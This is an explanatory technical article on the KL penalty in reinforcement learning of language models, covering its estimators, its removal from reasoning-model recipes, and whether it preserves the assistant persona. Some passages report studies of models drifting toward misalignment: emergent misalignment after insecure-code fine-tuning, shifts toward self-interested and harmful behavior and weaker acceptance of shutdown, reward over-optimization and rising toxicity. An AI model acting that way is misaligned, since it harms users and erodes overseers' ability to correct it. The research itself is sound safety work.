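# The KL Penalty in Reasoning-Model Reinforcement Learning, Its Removal, and Other Ways to Anchor a Model's Persona

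## Reinforcement learning, the reference model and the assistant persona

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and an update makes the better-graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL late in training, to a model that can already produce fluent text. For years, their standard method included a safeguard called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, named after the two mathematicians who defined the underlying measure. The penalty lowers the score more the further the model's output moves from that of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. In 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer, removed the penalty.

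The frozen copy is often a courteous, well-behaved assistant. The penalty may have kept that assistant's character in place, and removing it may have put the character at risk. Judging whether this is so requires knowing how training works, what the penalty computes, and what it means for a language model to have a character.

### Three stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities across a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt x, the model defines a distribution over all possible responses y, written π_θ(y | x), where θ are the model's adjustable parameters. RL researchers call this distribution a policy. Training changes θ, which shifts probability from some responses to others.

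In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts θ until the model predicts a vast body of text well, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, followed by fragments about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped.

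Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of the difference between those two answers. SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly ten thousand such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. After SFT, a model already has an assistant's format and manner.

In RL, which follows SFT, the model generates its own responses and learns from their scores instead of imitating text from an outside source. The source of the scores depends on the prompt.

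Lambert's book gives the chat prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A model could sympathize and suggest one quick rehearsal, or it could bluntly tell the user to stop overthinking it. No program can check which reply is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and the score from this reward model becomes the reward. Because the score only approximates what people want, a policy trained against it for too long can produce responses that score well but read terribly, full of repeated text or stray symbols. This failure is called over-optimization.

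For a mathematics prompt such as "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a short program can extract the final answer from the response, compare it with 77, and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Training on rewards like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Tülu 3 paper introduced the name in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. The check is much harder to exploit than a reward model, but it covers only the answer. A patient explanation, a curt one, and one that switches between English and Chinese all earn 1 if they end in 77. Many pipelines use both kinds of reward. The last stage of R1's training, for instance, combined verifiable problems with reward models for general preferences.

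### The penalized objective

KL divergence puts a number on how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The value is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

Return to the nervous speaker, and pretend that only two replies exist. The reference model, π_ref, gives the warm reply with probability 0.9 and the blunt one with probability 0.1. After some RL the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

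KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. With the policy first, KL divergence averages over the replies the policy now produces, so the penalty is largest for replies that have become common but that the reference model hardly ever gave. When the policy loses a habit, the penalty rises only because of whatever replaces it.

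The penalized objective, which RL then maximizes, is

J(π_θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward r for the policy's responses. The second is the policy's drift from the reference model, weighted by the coefficient β. At β = 0.1, an extra nat of drift lowers the objective unless it raises the average reward by at least 0.1. Both terms are averaged over the prompts in the RL training set, so the penalty reflects a change in how the model comforts a nervous speaker only if the set includes prompts of that kind.

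Suppose the blunt reply earns a reward of 1 and the warm one earns 0. Three possible policies then score as follows.

| Policy (warm / blunt) | KL from reference | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.5 the halfway policy is the best of the three. At β = 0.1 the near-complete reversal wins, and at β = 0 the reference model has dropped out of the objective altogether. (Among all possible policies, the best one for a given β above zero is a reweighted, or "tilted", version of the reference distribution.)

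Lambert gives two reasons why RLHF needs a KL penalty, neither of them specifically about the model's character. First, traditional RL starts from random behavior and has no abilities to preserve, whereas a language model enters RL with many abilities that the reward does not measure. Second, the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that stays near its starting point has less room to exploit the proxy's errors.

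### Personas and the assistant

Pretraining text comes from an enormous number of writers and contains many fictional characters. Predicting what any of these people will say next requires some model of their aims, knowledge and manner. Researchers call these simulated characters personas, though they often use the term loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) carefully defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Behavior can vary with the occasion, so someone who is formal at work and casual with friends is still one persona as long as their values stay consistent.

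*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the clearest account of how one assistant emerges from these many characters. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, meaning SFT and RL together, then refines one of them, "the Assistant", and users mainly interact with this character. Anthropic's plain-language summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that this refinement happens roughly within the space of existing personas.

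Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from training that has broader effects than developers intended. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can produce a model that expresses a wish to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. On the persona account, sabotaged code is evidence about the sort of character who would write it, and training strengthens that whole character. The account also explains why explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment. This second result is stronger evidence than the first, because the code is the same and only its implications about the writer have changed. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also supports the account. It fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant, although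 the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's persona.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is and lay out a range of views. At one end, the underlying network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters it runs. One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the neutral-engine view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers an agreeable task if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's turn from the point where the coin lands. It continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near even odds.

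Their other doubt concerns RL itself. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play Go by RL alone, with no characters to draw on. A long enough RL stage might likewise build behavior in a language model that belongs to no persona. The stage was short at first. By Lambert's figures, R1's RL took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. RL stages have since grown considerably. Marks and colleagues write that the predictions from their account did not seem to get worse during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but this is an impression they don't support with a measurement. If RL does build such behavior, even a method that preserved the Assistant perfectly would leave some of the system's behavior unanchored.

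### Two kinds of drift

People who describe the KL penalty as an anchor may mean that during training it keeps the model's skills and output statistics near where they began, or that it preserves the model's character. Statistical drift and persona drift often occur together, but they are different, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

The wording of a reasoning model's written reasoning is a clear example of statistical drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, with human language first, the reverse of the order in the KL penalty. The paper proves that rewarding only the final answer sets no upper limit on this divergence, while SFT on a fixed dataset does. The proof treats RLVR as any sequence of models whose expected reward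 never falls, with no KL term, so it shows how much drift the reward permits, not how far a given run will drift. In the paper's example, a small Llama model trained with RLVR on school mathematics confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it in its written reasoning, though its honesty and kindness need not have changed.

Persona drift is closer to what Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls disposition drift, a change in stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to gain influence. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, varying the share of it that was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B moved steadily toward self-interested and harmful behavior as the share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, looked unaffected up to a share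 of 75% and changed visibly only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model with the same parameters showed a shift at lower shares too. A single average over all the test questions would also have missed the effect, because it was concentrated in a few tendencies. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much RL moves a persona, but it does show that a persona can easily change without anyone noticing.

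A model's skills can also improve while its character gets worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. Under a neutral system prompt, the average toxicity score also rose, from about 18% for the assistants to 31% for models trained with RL and 42% for those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Larger KL shifts from the original assistant often went with greater deterioration of this kind, which suggests that KL divergence is a useful warning sign. But the study compared finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty.

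In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained from a common starting model with the KL penalty on. After RLVR, mean accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 83.5% to 86.1%, while a score for staying in character during role-play fell from 3.19 to 3.06. The penalty therefore did not fully prevent changes in behavior outside the reward, though the drop was small and playing a requested role is not the same as keeping a default character.

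The effect of a KL penalty on persona also depends on the reference model. Lambert writes that this is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from RL. In those cases π_ref already has an assistant's character, good or bad, and the penalty pulls toward it. Other developers follow DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment and begin RL directly from a base model. A penalty there would pull toward a model that simulates many characters and has no settled assistant persona to protect. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies the book, shows a run of this type on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the base model, which the software recorded but did not penalize, rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls the curve healthy, and it is healthy as a record of learning, but it does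 not show what persona the model ended up with.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two influential open recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL penalty in 2025, and many later recipes did the same. Their developers could point to good mathematics scores. It is harder to tell whether the change had a downside, because that depends on whether the penalty had been keeping the assistant's character stable and on what, if anything, keeps it stable now.

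## How the KL penalty is estimated and applied

The KL formula sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 responses of just ten tokens, which is too many for any computer to go through, so training software estimates the divergence from the responses it has already sampled. Developers calculate this estimate in several ways and apply it in more than one place, and these choices change what the penalty discourages.

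### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the RL method DeepSeek used to train R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each update uses 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 questions. GRPO calculates an advantage for each response by subtracting the mean reward of the group of responses to the same question, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the response's tokens.

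To estimate the penalty, the software runs each finished response through both π_θ and π_ref and records the log-probability each model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Neither model generates anything during this pass. Subtracting π_ref's log-probability from π_θ's gives the token's log ratio. These log ratios add up to the log ratio for the whole response, and the average of that sum approaches KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) as more responses are sampled from π_θ.

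The extra pass takes time and memory. A 7-billion-parameter reference model at two bytes per parameter occupies about 14 gigabytes, although a frozen model needs none of the additional memory that training requires. DeepSeek's system loads the reference model for this pass, then moves it from GPU memory to system memory or disk. Without the penalty, developers can skip both the pass and the reference model, which is attractive however the penalty affects learning.

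### From a controller to a constant

Lambert traces KL control to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017, before large language models. Ziegler and colleagues brought it to language models in 2019, in the first paper to apply RLHF to them. They did not fix β. They chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each step t to approach it:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

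β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

Here "clip" limits values to the stated range. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted by 12, the error e_t is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. No single step can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. This is gentler than doubling or halving β around a target, as the adaptive penalty did in the original 2017 paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm that became standard for RLHF.

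The controller made experiments comparable, because runs with different random seeds drifted by about the same amount. Developers have since mostly returned to a small constant β. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller. Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a constant 0.05, and DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1. A constant β sets the penalty per nat of divergence but does not set the total divergence, so two runs with the same β can finish at very different distances from the reference model.

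### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF includes the penalty in the reward. It subtracts β times the log ratio at each token and adds the reward model's score for the full response at the end. The algorithm treats the result as a fixed score and makes low-scoring responses less likely, whether the score is low because of a poor answer or a large drift. RL also credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so an early token that leads to drift later in the response is penalized for that drift too.

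GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, which training minimizes by gradient descent. It differentiates the KL estimate at each token directly, separately from the reward. An early token is therefore not penalized for drift it causes later in the response.

DeepSeek gives response length as a reason to prefer GRPO's placement. PPO maximizes the sum of rewards, so it penalizes the total drift over all tokens, which may discourage long responses. If a policy drifts by an average of 0.002 nats per token, a 1,000-token response accumulates 2 nats and a 10,000-token response accumulates 20. At β = 0.05, the penalty grows from 0.1 to 1.0, enough to cancel the reward for a right answer. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a GRPO objective that divides by the number of tokens, so both responses incur the same penalty.

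This matters for reasoning models, which improve partly by writing longer responses. But DeepSeek did not test the argument in isolation. In its comparison of PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, PPO was far behind at one common setting of an unrelated parameter and nearly level after tuning. PPO's use of a sum is also correct, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over tokens, and a longer response has more room to diverge. GRPO avoids the larger penalty on longer responses by penalizing a different quantity, the average drift per token.

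### Three estimates of the same divergence

The plain log ratio is a noisy estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that it can even come out negative, unlike the divergence itself. In a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained two steadier alternatives. With r = π_ref / π_θ for the sampled token, the three estimators are

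k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

If the earlier warm and blunt replies were one token each, with the same probabilities as before (0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model, 0.5 each under the policy), sampling the blunt token would give r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Then k1 = −ln 0.2 = 1.61, k2 = 1.61²/2 = 1.30, and k3 = 0.2 − 1 + 1.61 = 0.81.

| Estimator | Warm token (r = 1.8) | Blunt token (r = 0.2) | Average over the policy's samples |
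|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Both k1 and k3 are unbiased, averaging to the true 0.51 nats, but k3 varies much less and is never negative. The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages to zero over the policy's samples and cancels much of the noise. k2 is also steady, but it is biased, and the bias is large here because the two distributions are far apart. k3 is a sensible choice for monitoring drift.

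### A correct value with the wrong slope

GRPO doesn't only monitor k3, however. It differentiates it, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average slope.

The KL divergence depends on θ in two ways. A change in θ alters the log ratio for each response, and it also alters how often the policy produces that response. When the software differentiates an estimate computed on finished samples, it captures the change in the ratio and misses the change in frequency. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to θ, differentiation gives

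∇k1 = ∇log π_θ

∇k2 = −log r · ∇log π_θ

∇k3 = (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ.

The average of ∇log π_θ over the policy's own samples is always zero because probabilities must sum to 1. The gradient of k1 therefore averages to zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds only noise. The average of ∇k2 is exactly the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the intended penalty. The gradient of k3 is (1 − r)∇log π_θ, and the 1 contributes nothing on average. Since rπ_θ = π_ref, the −r term becomes an average over the reference model's probabilities. It equals the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which swaps the two distributions in the intended penalty.

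The two-token example confirms this. As the policy moves probability to the blunt token, the intended divergence rises at 2.20 nats per unit of probability. The average slope of k2 is also 2.20. The average slope of k1 is 0, and that of k3 is 1.60, the same as the slope of the reversed divergence.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives these results and identifies the problem in TRL, Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same conclusions, and the latter proposes a hybrid that combines k3's value with k2's slope. Tang and Munos call the regularizing effect of k3 "completely incidental". The effect comes entirely from the noise-reducing term r − 1. A developer could multiply that term by any constant and still have an unbiased estimate of the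 KL divergence, but the pull toward the reference model would scale with the constant and disappear if the constant were zero.

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference model, so k3 does keep the policy closer to the reference. Once there is a reward, though, the two penalties lead to different optimal policies, and Tang and Munos give formulas for both. Suppose again that the blunt token has a reward of 1 and the warm one 0, with β = 0.1. The optimal policy produces the warm token only 0.04% of the time under the intended penalty, but about 9% of the time under the one k3 applies. The reversed divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, so it grows very large when the policy almost stops producing something the reference model often produced. In principle, this makes k3 in the loss better than the textbook penalty at preserving the reference model's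 common behaviors.

That advantage depends on the policy still producing the habit during training. If the warm token's probability has fallen to 1%, a group of 16 responses has an 85% chance of not containing it, and those responses then lack the strong pull toward it. The match with the reversed divergence is also looser for long responses. Tang and Munos show that summing k3's slope over tokens compares the two models on text the policy wrote, while the reversed divergence over whole responses would compare them on text from the reference model. The sum is not the slope of any standard divergence between the models' full responses.

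*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the effects of these differences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and β between 0.05 and 1. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. When it remained stable, the Qwen model performed much as it did with no penalty, as expected from the zero average slope. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Training was stable with the other two combinations, k1 in the reward (as in PPO) and k3 in the loss (as in GRPO).

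Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which training had not covered. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the slope, which is unbiased for whole responses only with k1 in the reward. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the advantage, because the same β does not produce the same pull in both setups, and a smaller β gave higher scores in both. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show which version better preserves an assistant's manner or values.

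### Old samples and the missing weight

The results for k2 and k3 assume that the policy being trained also produced the samples. In most large runs, this is true only briefly. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches and made one update per batch, so after the first update the policy was no longer the one that had written the responses. On such samples, even the value of k3 no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction, though it is still a nonnegative measure of difference, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

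The usual correction is an importance weight, w = π_θ / π_old, where π_θ is the current policy and π_old is the policy that generated the samples. If π_θ gives a token probability 0.3 and π_old gave it 0.2, the token gets a weight of 1.5. GRPO applies this weight to the reward part of its objective. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO omits the weight from the KL part, and they proposed replacing k3 with w · k3.

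This repair also corrects the direction of the penalty. The weight w depends on θ, so differentiating w · k3 includes the change in sampling frequency that differentiating k3 alone misses. On fresh samples, w = 1 and the slope becomes (k3 + 1 − r) · ∇log π_θ, which simplifies to −log r · ∇log π_θ, the same as for k2. However, the correction works token by token, so it still ignores each token's effect on later drift. In a note on R1-style training, Hongyu Zang reaches the related conclusion that developers cannot simply move PPO's penalty from the reward to the loss when the samples are old. Zang proposes computing the KL term over the entire vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

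Zhang and colleagues built their corrected objectives into Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG) and used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. On AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, one RPG variant scored 50.7% at the end of training, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. The six-point lead over DAPO is the largest they advertise. The same variant led DAPO by less than three points on AIME 2024 and matched it on an easier set of problems. In a separate comparison with shorter responses, it finished about five points behind DAPO on the competition problems in OlympiadBench.

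These results do not show that a correctly weighted penalty beats no penalty. RPG also changes how training limits large importance weights, and no experiment adds or removes the KL weight alone. The coefficient β was 0.0001, so one nat of drift reduced the reward by 0.0001. A penalty that small is unlikely to explain most of the gain, but it had some influence, since raising β to 0.001 lowered the scores.

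RPG's penalty also measures drift from π_old, a recent, regularly replaced copy of the policy, rather than from the original assistant. This lets the software store π_old's log-probabilities for the sampled responses in advance, so training needs one model in GPU memory instead of two.

### What "with KL" can mean

By this point "a KL penalty" covers several different treatments.

| Setup | Estimate and placement | β | Reference model |
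|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | k1 in the reward | adjusted toward a target KL | frozen starting model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | k3 in the loss | 0.001 | copy of the policy, replaced every 400 steps |
| Shah and colleagues, one of four setups | k1 in the loss | 0.05 to 1 | frozen starting model |
| Zhang and colleagues | KL term with importance weights | 0.0001 | recent copy of the policy |

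Even β is hard to compare across these rows. GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation and averages the penalty over tokens, so a coefficient of 0.001 in GRPO sets a different trade-off between reward and KL than 0.001 does in PPO.

A paper that reports a result "with KL" may therefore have used a penalty with no average effect, as with k1 in the loss, or one that discourages the policy from losing the reference model's habits, as with k3. In the first case, the run may be nearly the same as one "without KL". For the assistant's character, the choice of reference model probably matters more than the estimator. A penalty measured from a recent copy of the policy can slow a change in character, but if the change continues, the copy soon has the new character too.

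## Why the penalized optimum is a reweighted reference model

When the reference model is fixed and the penalty has its textbook form, a few lines of algebra give the exact policy that maximizes the objective J. For any one prompt it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call π* the tilted distribution. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards get the same factor, so they appear in π* in the same ratio as in the reference model. This matters for a persona because in RLVR a right answer earns the same reward in any voice.

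### Four responses to one problem

Suppose a math problem has only four possible responses: a right and a wrong answer in the assistant's usual voice, and a right and a wrong answer in an odd voice, which might switch languages halfway through. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| Response | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, assistant voice | 0.20 | 0.380 | 0.800 |
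| Right, odd voice | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| Wrong, assistant voice | 0.70 | 0.490 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong, odd voice | 0.05 | 0.035 | under 0.0001 |
| *All right answers* | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.9999 |
| *All odd-voice answers* | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.200 |

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities of the two right answers by e ≈ 2.72 and those of the two wrong answers by 1. The results add up to Z = 1.43, and dividing by Z gives the third column. At β = 0.1, the factor for right answers is e^10, about 22,000, so the wrong answers have almost no probability left.

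The odd voice's share rises from 10% to 13% and then to 20%, even though the reward doesn't depend on voice. In the reference model, the odd voice is right half the time and the assistant voice only 22% of the time, so rewarding right answers indirectly favors the odd voice. The ratio of right answers in the assistant voice to right answers in the odd voice is 4:1 in every column, so the odd voice can never exceed 20%, its share of the reference model's right answers. The penalized optimum therefore lets the voice change only as far as voice and correctness are linked in the reference model.

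Tilting also cannot add new responses, because a response with zero probability under π_ref has zero probability under π*. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) observe in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that one method with a tilted target can only preserve or reweight what the frozen reference already contains.

The effect of a given β depends on how often the reference model is already right. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β at which the optimum is right 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. In the four-response example it is 0.30. If a run uses the same β for easy and hard problems, the optimum therefore has a different success rate on each.

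### Where the formula comes from

Written out for one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is Z · π*(y). Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum, leaving

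J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero only when the policy equals π*. Although the penalty alone measures distance from the reference model, adding the reward makes the objective measure distance from the tilted distribution π*.

We can check this at β = 1, where the highest possible score is ln Z, or 0.357. The unchanged reference model scores 0.25, because it is right a quarter of the time and has no penalty. Its divergence from π* is 0.107, which equals the gap between the two scores. The optimum π* has an average reward of 0.475 and a penalty of 0.118, which gives a score of 0.357.

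*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a calculus tool for maximizing under a constraint. This derivation shows that the optimum is stable because, at π*, every response has the same value of r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the reward minus the response's own contribution to the penalty. If one response had a higher value than the others, shifting some probability to it would raise J.

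### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then renormalizes. The tilt is the same calculation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence, and π* as the posterior, or updated belief. In the four-response example, the prior odds of a right answer are 1 to 3. At β = 1, the evidence favors right answers by a factor of 2.72, so the posterior odds are about 0.9 to 1. At β = 0.1, the posterior odds are about 7,300 to 1.

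The evidence is an imaginary observation that the response is "optimal", and the reward determines how probable that observation is for each response. The odd voice becomes more likely by ordinary inference, because anyone who knew the reference model's habits and learned that a response was right would raise their estimate that it was in the odd voice from 10% to 20%.

The posterior for a real language model covers every possible response, which is too many to list. Korbak and colleagues point out that penalized RL approximates it by variational inference, which adjusts a manageable distribution (here the network's) until it is as close to the posterior as possible. They argue that RLHF works because it moves the model toward the posterior, not because it maximizes reward. Part of their case is that RL without the penalty reduces the model to a few repetitive outputs. That was a fair summary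 of the experiments available in 2022, but it no longer holds as a general rule, because developers have since trained strong reasoning models with β = 0.

The Bayesian reading links the penalty to other ways of steering a model. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about human preferences. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, place RL with a KL penalty alongside prompting. Prompting conditions the model on the words that come before the text, and RL with a KL penalty conditions it on the text getting a high score. They are unsure, though, whether a model after RLHF is still well described as a predictor.

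If π* is a posterior, we should be able to sample from it without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose parameters the researchers cannot access. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. A small separate model estimates how well each will turn out, and at intervals the method drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. On simulated shopping, science experiments and a Minecraft-style crafting game, it beat prompting, and with enough parallel attempts it also beat GRPO. Because the underlying model never changes, its manner on all other tasks stays the same, which a penalty on training cannot guarantee.

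### A very small penalty and no penalty

As β shrinks toward zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In the example, 80% of its answers are in the assistant voice and 20% are in the odd voice. At exactly β = 0, however, the objective has no unique optimum. The following four policies are always right and differ only in voice.

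| Assistant voice / odd voice | KL from reference (nats) | Score at β = 0.001 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1.61 | 0.9984 | 1 |
| 80% / 20% | 1.39 | 0.9986 | 1 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.9984 | 1 |
| 0% / 100% | 3.00 | 0.9970 | 1 |

With any penalty at all, the 80/20 policy comes first. With none, the four tie, along with every other mixture of right answers.

The first and third rows have exactly the same score. A policy that never uses the odd voice incurs the same penalty as one that uses it half the time, because the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's mixture of voices rather than toward the assistant's voice.

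At β = 0.001, the best and worst rows are also only 0.0016 apart, or one extra right answer in about 620. An optimizer that learns from a few hundred noisy samples at a time may take very long to respond to a difference that small, so a tiny penalty determines the model's voice much less reliably in a real run than in theory.

When β = 0, the outcome depends on the optimizer's update rule. A simple learner might store one adjustable number (a logit) for each of the four responses and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. Each update is proportional to the response's current probability, so the more common right answer gains faster. By the time 95% of the learner's answers are right, the ratio between the two voices has grown from 4:1 to about 32:1. A learner that follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, keeps the ratio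 at 4:1 throughout. Neither calculation predicts how a language model will behave, because a language model shares its parameters across all prompts and learns from samples. But they show that removing the penalty needn't favor the odd voice, and in the first case the assistant voice gains at its expense.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected return causes policies to settle on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. When responses have unequal rewards, expected return is indeed highest if the policy always gives the best one. But any split of probability among responses with exactly equal rewards gives the same expected return, so a collapse onto one of them comes from the learning process.

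Exact equality is a strict condition, however. If one response earns δ more than another, the tilt changes their ratio by a factor of exp(δ/β). Suppose a small bonus for tidy formatting gives the odd voice an extra 0.01. At β = 0.1, the ratio of right answers in the assistant voice to those in the odd voice falls only from 4:1 to 3.6:1. At β = 0.001, the factor is again about 22,000, and the assistant voice falls to roughly one right answer in 5,500. So a very small β preserves the reference model's mixture of voices only if nothing in the reward, including length limits and style scores, favors one of them.

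### If the penalty runs in the opposite direction

GRPO's usual estimator, placed in the loss, has the slope of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), at least for single tokens. With that divergence as the penalty, the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt. The derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) ),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference probability still appears multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward alone, so equally rewarded responses keep their ratio. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, prove the same property for a broad family of divergences that includes both directions of KL.

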